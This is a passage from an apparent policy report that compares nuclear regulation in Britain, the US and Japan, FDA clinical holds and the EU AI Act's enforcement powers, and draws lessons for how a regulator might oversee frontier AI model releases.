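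A safety case can go wrong if the people writing it start from the conclusion. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and concluded that those involved had assumed it was safe. The British system has also drawn complaints about cost, and a government-commissioned taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in 2025 that overly complex and risk-averse regulation had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants.

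If AI developers had to submit safety cases, a regulator wouldn't need a detailed rulebook for a technology that changes every few months. In the power-grid case, the developer believes that a competent attacker could do as well without its model. Under the British approach, it would have to support that belief with evidence before the release. But officials would still need to decide how much evidence was enough, and they have far less experience of AI failures than the ONR has of reactors.

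### The 2025 order and the NRC's independence

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations. It sets new licensing deadlines, to be enforced by caps on the fees the NRC can charge. The order also calls for staff cuts and tells the agency to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk. The NRC's mission must now include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". In 2024, Congress had already told the agency not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The NRC now has part of the AEC's double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, though it doesn't build or fund reactors as the AEC did.

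The NRC finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026, a month before the deadline. The rule lets applicants rely on test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War departments (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that affect safety. A week later the agency finalised a rule to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a much broader proposal of 553 pages.

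In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The timetable in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had given the rule a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". Focusing experts on new designs is sensible if someone can tell in advance which issues matter, but at Davis-Besse the NRC had known about acid corrosion for decades and did not treat it as urgent.

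It is too early to know how these changes will affect safety. The NRC can still refuse to approve a reactor when it faces a deadline. But with fewer staff and a president pressing for more reactors, it may prefer to approve one on weaker evidence. Elected leaders are entitled to decide how much safety is worth paying for, and setting a public deadline is a fairly open way to do so. Dismissing commissioners gives a president influence over individual decisions that is harder to see.

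### The dismissals and *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and Hanson said Trump had given none. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals. In May Trump had also dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the NTSB, whose members had the same legal protection.

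That protection depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president as other officials did. The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

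The case concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the same reasoning very likely applies to the NRC, since it writes binding rules and orders companies to close reactors. The NTSB's position is less clear because it cannot regulate anyone, but it can subpoena companies and it hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has penalised. Chief Justice Roberts's examples of offices without executive power were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and the NTSB resembles neither.

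The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. Such officials may make the decisions that companies most dislike. Stello, for example, ordered the Peach Bottom shutdown as the NRC's executive director, not as a commissioner. Congress could let a similar official at an AI regulator stop a release and could allow the official's dismissal only for cause, but the courts might strike down that protection.

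### What Congress can still do for an AI regulator

Congress has some safer options, several of which the Congressional Research Service sets out. One is a quorum rule, which would prevent the agency from acting with too few members. If a president dismissed most of them, the Senate would have to confirm replacements before the agency could act again. This would deter dismissals at an agency that licenses AI models, because no new model could get a licence in the meantime. But the rule would backfire at an agency that can only stop releases, since a president who wanted no interference could leave the seats empty.

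Important decisions could also require more than a simple majority. On a commission divided between the parties, at least one member from the minority party would then have to agree. But after *Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss the minority members too, so this rule would also need a quorum rule.

Congress could also require the agency's technical staff to publish their assessment before the leaders vote, and require the leaders to give reasons if they depart from it. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. They would not protect anyone from being fired, but a court could overturn a decision that ignored them. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer without an adequate written explanation, which such a rule would have forbidden. The law would have to set very short deadlines for the assessment and the reasons to be useful in a ten-day dispute over an AI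 model.

A body that belongs to Congress may offer the strongest job protection. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. GAO is one example, and its head serves a 15-year term that a president cannot cut short. A similar body could assess frontier models and report its findings to Congress and the public. It could not license a model or order a developer to withdraw one, because the Court has long barred Congress from giving executive power to officials it controls. An AI safety board with powers like those proposed in Congress would therefore have to belong to the executive branch, without that protection.

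## Japan's nuclear regulators before and after Fukushima

Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in September 2012, 37 years after the United States. The change followed the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off the power supply and three reactors melted down. Before the change, the safety regulator was an agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent authority now regulates the same companies and many of the same reactors. Comparing the two regulators is a fairly direct way to test whether independence changes decisions, though the disaster also changed public opinion and the safety rules.

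### The safety agency inside the ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) began work in 2001 as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. METI's officials changed jobs every few years, so someone who inspected reactors at NISA might have come from a job promoting nuclear power and might later return to one. They had little time to learn the subject and little reason to upset future colleagues. In 2011 the ministry counted 68 retired officials who had taken senior or advisory posts at power companies over the previous half-century.

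NISA sometimes helped promote nuclear power. Chubu Electric disclosed that in 2007 the agency had asked it to arrange favourable audience questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant. Chubu said it had refused.

### What the Diet's commission found

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own commission in December 2011 and gave it legal power to demand documents. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and describes their relationship as regulatory capture.

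According to the commission, TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the plant's grounds could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this but gave the company no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the ground around the four oldest reactors was only 10 metres above the sea. Its managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

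A geologist on an expert panel advising NISA also raised a warning in June 2009, asking why TEPCO had disregarded a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in the year 869. NISA still accepted the company's interim report on earthquake safety the next month.

That report was part of a check of old reactors against seismic guidelines the government had tightened in 2006. NISA had asked for the check but had no legal power to force upgrades. TEPCO was supposed to finish by June 2009 but privately postponed the date to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had made none of the necessary reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down.

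The commission also criticized the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that advised the government. In the early 1990s, this advisory body decided that utilities did not need to prepare their reactors for a long loss of all power, and then asked the utilities to draft the justification. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plant operators to prepare for severe damage of this kind. NISA learned about those measures but did not pass them on to the utilities.

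A tougher regulator might not have prevented the meltdowns. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable to people who had fled the area. The majority reasoned that any seawall the government might have ordered, based on official earthquake forecasts, would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. The dissenting judge thought making the buildings watertight would have helped.

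### An independent authority with power over old reactors

The Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) replaced both bodies with a five-member commission, the NRA. It is formally part of the Environment Ministry, but under the law its members exercise their authority independently. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. To dismiss a member for incapacity or misconduct, the prime minister must hear the NRA's opinion and get the consent of both houses. American nuclear commissioners never had this much protection from dismissal, even before *Trump v. Slaughter*.

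The NRA can enter the site of an accident, question people and impound documents. The maximum fine for giving it a false report in such an investigation is only 300,000 yen, about $2,000. Its leverage over a utility therefore comes mainly from its power to refuse permission to operate, as does the American NRC's.

A supplementary provision of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's founding act bars the Authority's staff from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear power, with exceptions only in the first five years. It doesn't bar officials of those bodies from joining the Authority. Most of the Authority's first staff came from NISA, and by 2022 former METI officials held its three most senior staff posts.

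The rules on choosing commissioners were weaker. In July 2012 the government decided to exclude anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. The law itself bars only people who currently work in the industry. In 2014 a new government set the stricter rules aside and appointed a nuclear engineer with recent industry ties. A seismologist whom the utilities considered too strict left the NRA at the same time.

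A revised reactor law also let the NRA apply new standards to existing plants and stop any that failed to meet them, powers that NISA had lacked. The standards took effect in July 2013. In March 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant became the first to shut down under this law, because its owner had not finished a mandatory anti-terrorism facility by the deadline. The NRA has since become more flexible. In August 2026 it avoided a shutdown by extending the deadlines for such facilities (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*).

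### Twenty-five applications

Utilities have applied to restart 25 existing reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. By the autumn of 2026, the NRA had approved 18 and refused one, Chubu had withdrawn two applications, and four were still under review. Fifteen of the approved reactors had restarted. Utilities also permanently closed 11 reactors outside Fukushima after 2011, often because upgrading an old or small reactor would not have been profitable. The new standards therefore probably took more reactors out of service than the one the NRA refused.

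The table gives some of the review times, mostly from JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a list kept by an industry association.

| Reactor | Application | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | 1 year 2 months |
| Tokai 2 | May 2014 | Approved September 2018 | 4 years 4 months |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | 9 years |
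| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025 | 12 years |
| Hamaoka 4 | February 2014 | Withdrawn September 2026 | 12 years 7 months |

Officials had at first suggested that a review would take about six months. The utilities caused some of the delay, since several took years to produce convincing evidence about faults near their plants. Approval also does not guarantee a restart. Tokai 2 passed its review in 2018 but is still shut, partly because of construction defects in its seawall, and a court ruled against its operation in 2021 because local evacuation plans were inadequate.

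### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

The 2013 standards prohibit reactor buildings above an active fault, which could tear the foundations apart in an earthquake. An NRA panel concluded in May 2013, and again in March 2015, that such a fault lay under the second reactor at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied for a restart review in November 2015.

In 2020 the NRA found that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application without saying so. The NRA interrupted the review twice over the quality of the company's data and, in 2023, told it to submit a corrected application.

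The review then came down to two questions about the K fault, a crack the company had found in a trench near the reactor. On 31 May 2024 the review team concluded that the fault might be active, which under the rules means it could have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. On 26 July it concluded that the fault might continue under the reactor. The company had failed to rule out either possibility. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) quotes the team as saying that an active fault under the building "cannot be denied". The NRA adopted a draft decision in August, took public comments and formally refused the application on 13 November.

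The company had to show that the ground at Tsuruga 2 was safe, and the reactor stayed shut while it tried. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, American officials had hesitated to close a reactor without proof that it was dangerous. The NRA's refusal to let Tsuruga 2 restart went against the government's policy of restarting more reactors, so it is good evidence that the NRA can make an unwelcome decision. Refusing was easier than closing a working plant, though, because the reactor had been off since May 2011.

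Writing for a group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa called the decision sound but said the NRA could have ended the review earlier (*Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault Under Tsuruga Unit 2 Reactor*). Kamisawa also blamed earlier regulators for overlooking the much larger Urazoko fault, which runs 250 metres from the reactor. The company still plans to reapply.

### The earthquake data from Hamaoka

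The Hamaoka plant is in the zone where Japan expects a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast. Chubu shut it down in May 2011 at the request of the prime minister, who had no legal power to order it. To restart two of the reactors, the company had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face.

Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and picked the one closest to the average as the representative wave. Its employees had actually chosen a wave they liked and then selected the other 19 to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

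The NRA did not notice this and in September 2023 accepted Chubu's ground acceleration estimate of 1,200 gal as reasonable, Xinhua reports. Employees had raised concerns inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA began asking questions only after a tip-off in 2025.

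The NRA suspended the review nine days after Chubu admitted the problem in January 2026, citing a loss of confidence, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)*. In July it announced that Chubu had tried to hide data even after the inquiry began, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). In September the company withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On 9 December the NRA provisionally rated the case at the most serious of its four levels. Jiji Press' *Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026) reports that all five commissioners also agreed not to conduct any new review, even if Chubu reapplies, and that NRA staff proposed a further investigation of 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

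The manipulation began by 2012 at the latest. A source quoted in nuclear-news' *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) suggests that it may have started after an earthquake in 2009, while NISA was the regulator. So the move to an independent regulator did not stop the manipulation, and may even have given staff more reason to continue it, because the lawyers found that staff felt pressure from managers over delays to the restart. Independence seems to have made more difference after the deception was known.

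### Independence or the disaster?

The NRA has clearly been stricter than NISA, but any Japanese regulator would probably have become stricter after Fukushima. It was also easier for the NRA to be strict, because nearly all the reactors were already off when it started. It could leave them off while it asked questions, whereas NISA would have had to shut down a working plant.

A decision made in the summer of 2012, after the accident but before the NRA existed, helps separate the two explanations. Ministers restarted two reactors at the Ohi plant, relying on computer-based stress tests that NISA had approved. The disaster alone had evidently not made ministers and NISA willing to wait for new standards. But western Japan was short of electricity that summer, and the NRA later let the same reactors run until their next scheduled inspection.

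The NRA has also given way on a question that mattered to the government. In February 2023 it voted 4 to 1 for a change that lets utilities run reactors beyond 60 years by not counting time spent shut down for reviews. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the longer a safety review took, the older a reactor could be when it operated. NRA staff had discussed the change privately with METI before the commissioners asked them to work on it, although the 2012 reform was supposed to prevent such talks.

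Because of this caution, Japan burned more imported fuel and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher prices led to more than a thousand deaths between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less. Slow reviews can't have caused many of those deaths, since the NRA received its first applications only in July 2013. The harm from later delays is harder to dismiss, especially for reactors that eventually passed review.

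### Which limits would apply to an AI regulator

An AI regulator would depend on company data in almost the same way. A developer could test a model under many settings and present a mild result as typical, much as Chubu did with its seismic waves. To guard against this, the regulator could require the developer to commit to a test method in advance and hand over the results of every run, and could repeat some of the tests itself. Model tests are easier to repeat than earthquakes, if the regulator has access to the model and enough computing power.

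Slow reviews would be as serious a problem for AI under Japan's system as under American licensing. The burden of proof that worked at Tsuruga would also be hard to apply to AI. If the developer in the power-grid case had to show that harm from its model "cannot" happen, it could never release anything. The NRA could use a demanding test because its rules limited the question to whether a fault under the building had moved within a stated period. An AI regulator would need similarly specific questions, such as whether the model lets people without expertise carry out an attack they could not manage with existing tools.

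A ban on regulatory officials returning to the ministry that promotes the industry would be less useful in AI, where officials are more likely to leave for a developer. Extending the ban to jobs at AI companies would protect the regulator's independence but could deter the specialists it most needs to hire. A waiting period before officials can join a company might be a tolerable compromise.

The power to apply new standards to existing products would probably matter more for AI than it did for reactors, because people keep discovering what a model can do after its release. This power would work for models that run on the developer's own servers, but no regulator can recall every copy of a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers it runs on.

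An AI regulator set up before any disaster would also lack the public support that the NRA had in 2012, and the products it oversees would already be in use. In that respect it would start out more like NISA.

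## The US Food and Drug Administration's power to halt drug trials

When a company wants to test a new drug on people, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object, and if it does nothing, the trial may begin. In Japan, by contrast, one nuclear reactor stayed shut for the twelve years the regulator took to approve its restart. The FDA can also stop a trial later, if necessary by telephone. An order blocking or stopping a trial is called a clinical hold, and the FDA issues hundreds a year, often before anyone has taken the drug. Acting quickly is much harder for the FDA once a drug is on sale, as a dispute over a gene therapy showed in July 2025.

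### Thirty days to object

The company, or "sponsor", starts by sending the FDA an investigational new drug application. This contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a brochure on known risks for the trial's doctors. It also includes a protocol, which sets out who will get the drug, at what dose, and what the doctors will measure. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold or gives permission sooner. Until it takes effect, no doctor may give the drug to a trial participant. These rules are in part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

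Trials expose more people to the drug at each stage. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 up to several thousand. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. Unlike a trial, which can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object, sales can't begin until the FDA approves the drug.

Small trials miss rare harms. If none of 80 participants suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be almost 4 percent, because the upper limit at the usual 95 percent confidence level is about three divided by the number of participants. With 3,000 participants, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. Expanding trials in stages limits how many people a bad drug can hurt before researchers discover the harm.

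The sponsor must also report new dangers as they appear. It must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious and unexpected reactions. The 15-day rule also covers animal and laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, whoever ran the tests. Boeing's employees had no such duty to tell the aviation regulator about the "catastrophic" simulator test in 2012.

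### How a clinical hold works

A hold on a proposed trial prevents anyone from receiving the drug. If the trial is already running, the sponsor must stop recruiting, and patients should stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A full hold covers every trial under the application, while a partial hold covers only some of them or part of one protocol.

The FDA can halt a phase 1 trial if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the doctors are unqualified, if the investigator brochure is misleading or incomplete, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. Another ground covers trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude people who could have children. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also halt a trial if its design is clearly too weak to meet its own objectives.

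The FDA can stop a drug trial solely because the sponsor hasn't supplied enough evidence. This avoids the Catch-22 at Davis-Besse, where American nuclear officials wanted proof of danger before closing the reactor.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. If that fails, the director of the division reviewing the drug can order the hold by telephone with a brief reason, and must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't. Congress made this reply a legal requirement in 1997. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met the deadline for 263 of the 288 responses in its 2024 fiscal year, or 91 percent.

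If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold. A new trial, by contrast, can begin if the FDA does not respond in time.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the reviewing officials to reconsider and then request a meeting with their managers. It can suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, though the agency doesn't have to. Lawsuits seem to be rare, perhaps because a sponsor will later need the same agency's approval to sell the drug. One company, Regenxbio, sued in November 2019, complaining that the FDA had given no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020.

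### How often the FDA uses holds

In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre, which handles most medicines, received 1,410 initial applications to test drugs in people. It put 125 of them on hold within the 30-day review period. Problems with manufacturing were the most common reason, followed by concerns about the trial itself and then about toxicity in animals. More than half of the applications put on hold were allowed to proceed within a year.

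The rate varies a lot between kinds of product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that the FDA's first response was much more often unfavourable for drugs made from plants. The FDA's biologics centre, which oversees vaccines and gene therapies, has cut its rate by two-thirds since 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024).

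| Applications | Number | Share put on hold |
|---|---|---|
| First applications to the drug centre, fiscal 2013 | 1,410 | 8.9% |
| Cancer drugs, 2014–2017 | 956 | 7.8% |
| Plant-based drugs, up to 2020 | 739 | About 25%, including applications withdrawn |
| Biologics, fiscal 2021 | Not given | 26% |
| Biologics, fiscal 2024 to the third quarter | Not given | 8.4% |

An official at the biologics centre credited the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, better staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. The fall is good news if early advice led to better applications. But such a steep change in three years suggests the rate depends on how the agency works as well as on how dangerous the drugs are.

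Holds at the drug centre rose over part of the same period. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports 380 holds there in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, of which 259 were full and 121 partial. That is still a small number compared with the 15,124 applications that had some activity at the centre in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*.

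Evidence on how long holds last is more limited. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, about 80 percent had ended when the count ended, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was a death or other adverse event. The true average duration is probably longer, because the 6.2-month figure excludes holds that were still in force. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds. CGTLive (2024) reports the same limitation for a similar analysis by Venkatesh and Pacifici.

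Most holds end, but that does not show whether they were necessary. Some sponsors will have fixed a real danger, and others will have lost half a year over paperwork while patients waited for a treatment.

Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may begin its questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold. Sceptics suspect that the agency does this to give itself more time because the deadline is so short. The head of the biologics centre instead blamed inexperienced sponsors, applications with important information missing and a growing number of trials, but acknowledged that his staff's workload played a part. Both explanations are plausible. A regulator that can stop a trial for lack of information can always extend its own deadline by doing so, and a busy one will be tempted to.

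### The dispute over Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a one-time gene therapy for it. The FDA put its trials on hold for two months in 2018. In 2023 it allowed the company to start selling the drug on preliminary evidence, although some of the agency's own scientists doubted that it worked. In 2024 the FDA gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and extended the preliminary approval to those who couldn't. By then, a clinical trial had failed to meet its main goal of improving patients' movement, according to Axios' *Drugmaker refuses FDA request to pull gene therapy* (2025).

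Two teenage boys who could not walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. The company announced the deaths in March and June 2025, and in June it stopped shipping the drug for patients who cannot walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy in a phase 1 trial for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. That therapy used the same modified virus as Elevidys to carry genes into the body. Sarepta told the FDA about his liver failure on 20 June and his death on 3 July, but the public learned of the death only in mid-July, from media reports.

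On 18 July the FDA ordered a hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials, citing an "unreasonable and significant risk" to participants. The FDA said that its leaders met the company the same day and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys voluntarily, and that the company refused. Sarepta (2025) called the request "informal" and said that its data showed no new danger for patients who could walk.

Sarepta was legally entitled to refuse the FDA's request to halt shipments of Elevidys. Even during a trial, FDA comments are "solely advisory" under the drug rules unless they come with a hold order, and Elevidys was already on sale. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) explains that formally withdrawing a drug can take months or even years, so the agency usually asks the company to withdraw it voluntarily, and companies almost always agree.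 In 2023 the FDA withdrew a drug for preventing premature birth about two and a half years after its own drug centre proposed the withdrawal.

The agency had faster options. It can suspend the licence of a product like Elevidys if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the product no longer qualifies for its licence and is therefore "a danger to health", under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Suspension of license*. A suspension immediately ends permission to ship the product, according to *License Revocation or Suspension*, an archived FDA staff manual. The FDA must then begin proceedings to revoke the licence, unless the company agrees to wait. Revocation requires notice and the offer of a hearing, according to eCFR's *Revocation of license*. The FDA could also have ordered a recall, but according to pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use*, Sarepta could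 have challenged it in court, where the agency would have had to prove that it had solid grounds.

The FDA would have had a hard time establishing those grounds for patients who could walk. Both boys who died of liver failure after taking Elevidys were unable to walk, and the FDA had given the drug full approval for patients who could walk just a year earlier. Uncertainty about the risk had been enough to stop a trial, but it was a much weaker basis for taking an approved drug off the market.

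On 21 July Sarepta reversed its decision and said it would pause all American shipments from the close of business the next day. The FDA had not ordered the pause, but it had made Sarepta's refusal public, and Sarepta needed the agency's agreement on a new safety label. The company's shares had fallen by more than a third on the day of the request. A company that didn't expect to need the FDA again might have held out.

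The FDA then reviewed the evidence on patients who could walk, including the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, which it concluded was unrelated to Elevidys. On 28 July it recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for these patients. In November 2025 it approved a new label that excluded patients who could not walk and added the agency's most prominent warning, about fatal liver failure. It also required the company to study the liver risk in about 200 patients. The FDA changed the label using a power Congress had given it over the labelling of drugs already on sale. Elevidys was still available in July 2026, though Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reports declining sales.

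### A clinical hold for AI models

Suppose a law required the developer in the power-grid case to notify a regulator 30 days before a release, which could go ahead unless the regulator objected. (An American proposal for access to AI models uses 45 days.) The evaluator's warning, ten days before the release, would arrive in time for the regulator to object. An official could telephone the developer the same day and stop the release because the developer had not supplied enough information to judge whether its model helped attackers. The regulator would not have to wait for a blackout or prove that one was likely.

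Letting AI releases proceed unless a regulator objects within 30 days would burden developers less than requiring a licence, since most releases would need no formal decision. But if a hold lasted as long as the average one on a gene therapy, the developer could have a better model to sell by the time it ended. A new AI regulator would also have few staff and little experience, so it might let dangerous models through unexamined or object on the 29th day to gain time. The FDA still faces the same pressures after decades of practice.

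Drug trial practice could also help with the disagreement itself. The developer's claim that a competent attacker could do as well without the model is a claim about a comparison group. Before a drug sponsor sees the results of a trial, it has to choose its comparison group and its endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug worked. At a meeting before phase 3, the FDA and the sponsor can agree on the trial's design and record the agreement in the minutes. The agency then presumes that the design is adequate unless the science changes significantly. The FDA also reviews some protocols in detail beforehand, and in fiscal 2024 it returned 102 of 107 such reviews within 45 days.

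An AI regulator and a developer could similarly agree to give one group of testers the model and another group only existing tools, and have both attack a simulated power grid. They would decide in advance how large a difference between the groups' success rates should delay release. They could still disagree about whether the simulation was realistic, but the developer could no longer choose its standard of comparison after seeing an unfavorable result.

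Staged release could work faster in AI than in medicine. Doctors may have to wait two months to see whether a patient's liver fails, but a widely used model can perform millions of tasks in a day, so its developer could quickly find fairly rare accidental failures. The developer would learn much less about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can wait for the full release. Participants in drug trials also agree to the risk they take, whereas a blackout caused by an AI system would affect people who never agreed to that risk.

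A fair objection to the comparison is that AI has no equivalent of a trial protocol, which specifies one drug, a dose and a type of patient. A general-purpose model has no dose, and people will use it for purposes that nobody listed. Unlike a drug that no patient has taken, a model can also cause harm before its release, because the developer's staff may let it write software or operate the company's systems. A hold on the release would come too late to prevent an accident during that internal use.

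A law could partly answer this objection by defining the stages by access instead of purpose. The first stage might be internal use by a few staff on isolated computers, followed by wider internal use, then release to vetted customers and finally to the public. The developer would have to notify the regulator of each step, and the regulator could use a partial hold to keep a model at one stage or remove a particular tool. At every stage, the developer would have to report serious incidents within days, as drug sponsors do.

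The rules for developers' internal use of AI models would be the hardest to enforce. A company would struggle to run a drug trial in secret because hospitals, outside doctors and ethics committees take part, but only a developer's employees might know that a model had moved from an isolated computer to the company network. The regulator would need inspectors inside the laboratory or protected whistleblowers. The law would also have to define when internal testing becomes internal use, which is harder to identify than the first dose given to a person, the equivalent point in drug law.

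The Elevidys dispute also suggests formally classing a model's first months with customers as a trial. The regulator could then still stop the model for lack of evidence, without having to show that an approved product was dangerous. Developers would want this period to be short, and customers might hesitate to build their businesses on a model that the regulator could halt by telephone.

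## The European Union's AI Office and its scientific panel

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to an AI model, test it and have it taken off the European market. These are probably the most complete powers over frontier models in any democracy's law. The Commission uses them through its AI Office, which also receives warnings from a panel of 60 outside experts. But a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission, and the Commission has no equivalent of the 30 days American drug regulators have to object before a clinical trial begins. In the first four months it sent companies questions and did not publicly use any of its stronger powers.

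### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it.

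These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them started a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers have since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

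### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce these rules, so a national regulator can only ask it to act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor developers and gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain about its developer. The table lists what the Commission can do next.

| Article | What the Commission may do | What it needs first |
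|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A stated purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | Consultation with the AI Board of member states, and either inadequate answers or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93(1)(a) | Require the developer to meet its duties | A judgment that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(1)(b) | Require measures that reduce a risk | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
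| 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A judgment that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the developer | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the developer to reply |

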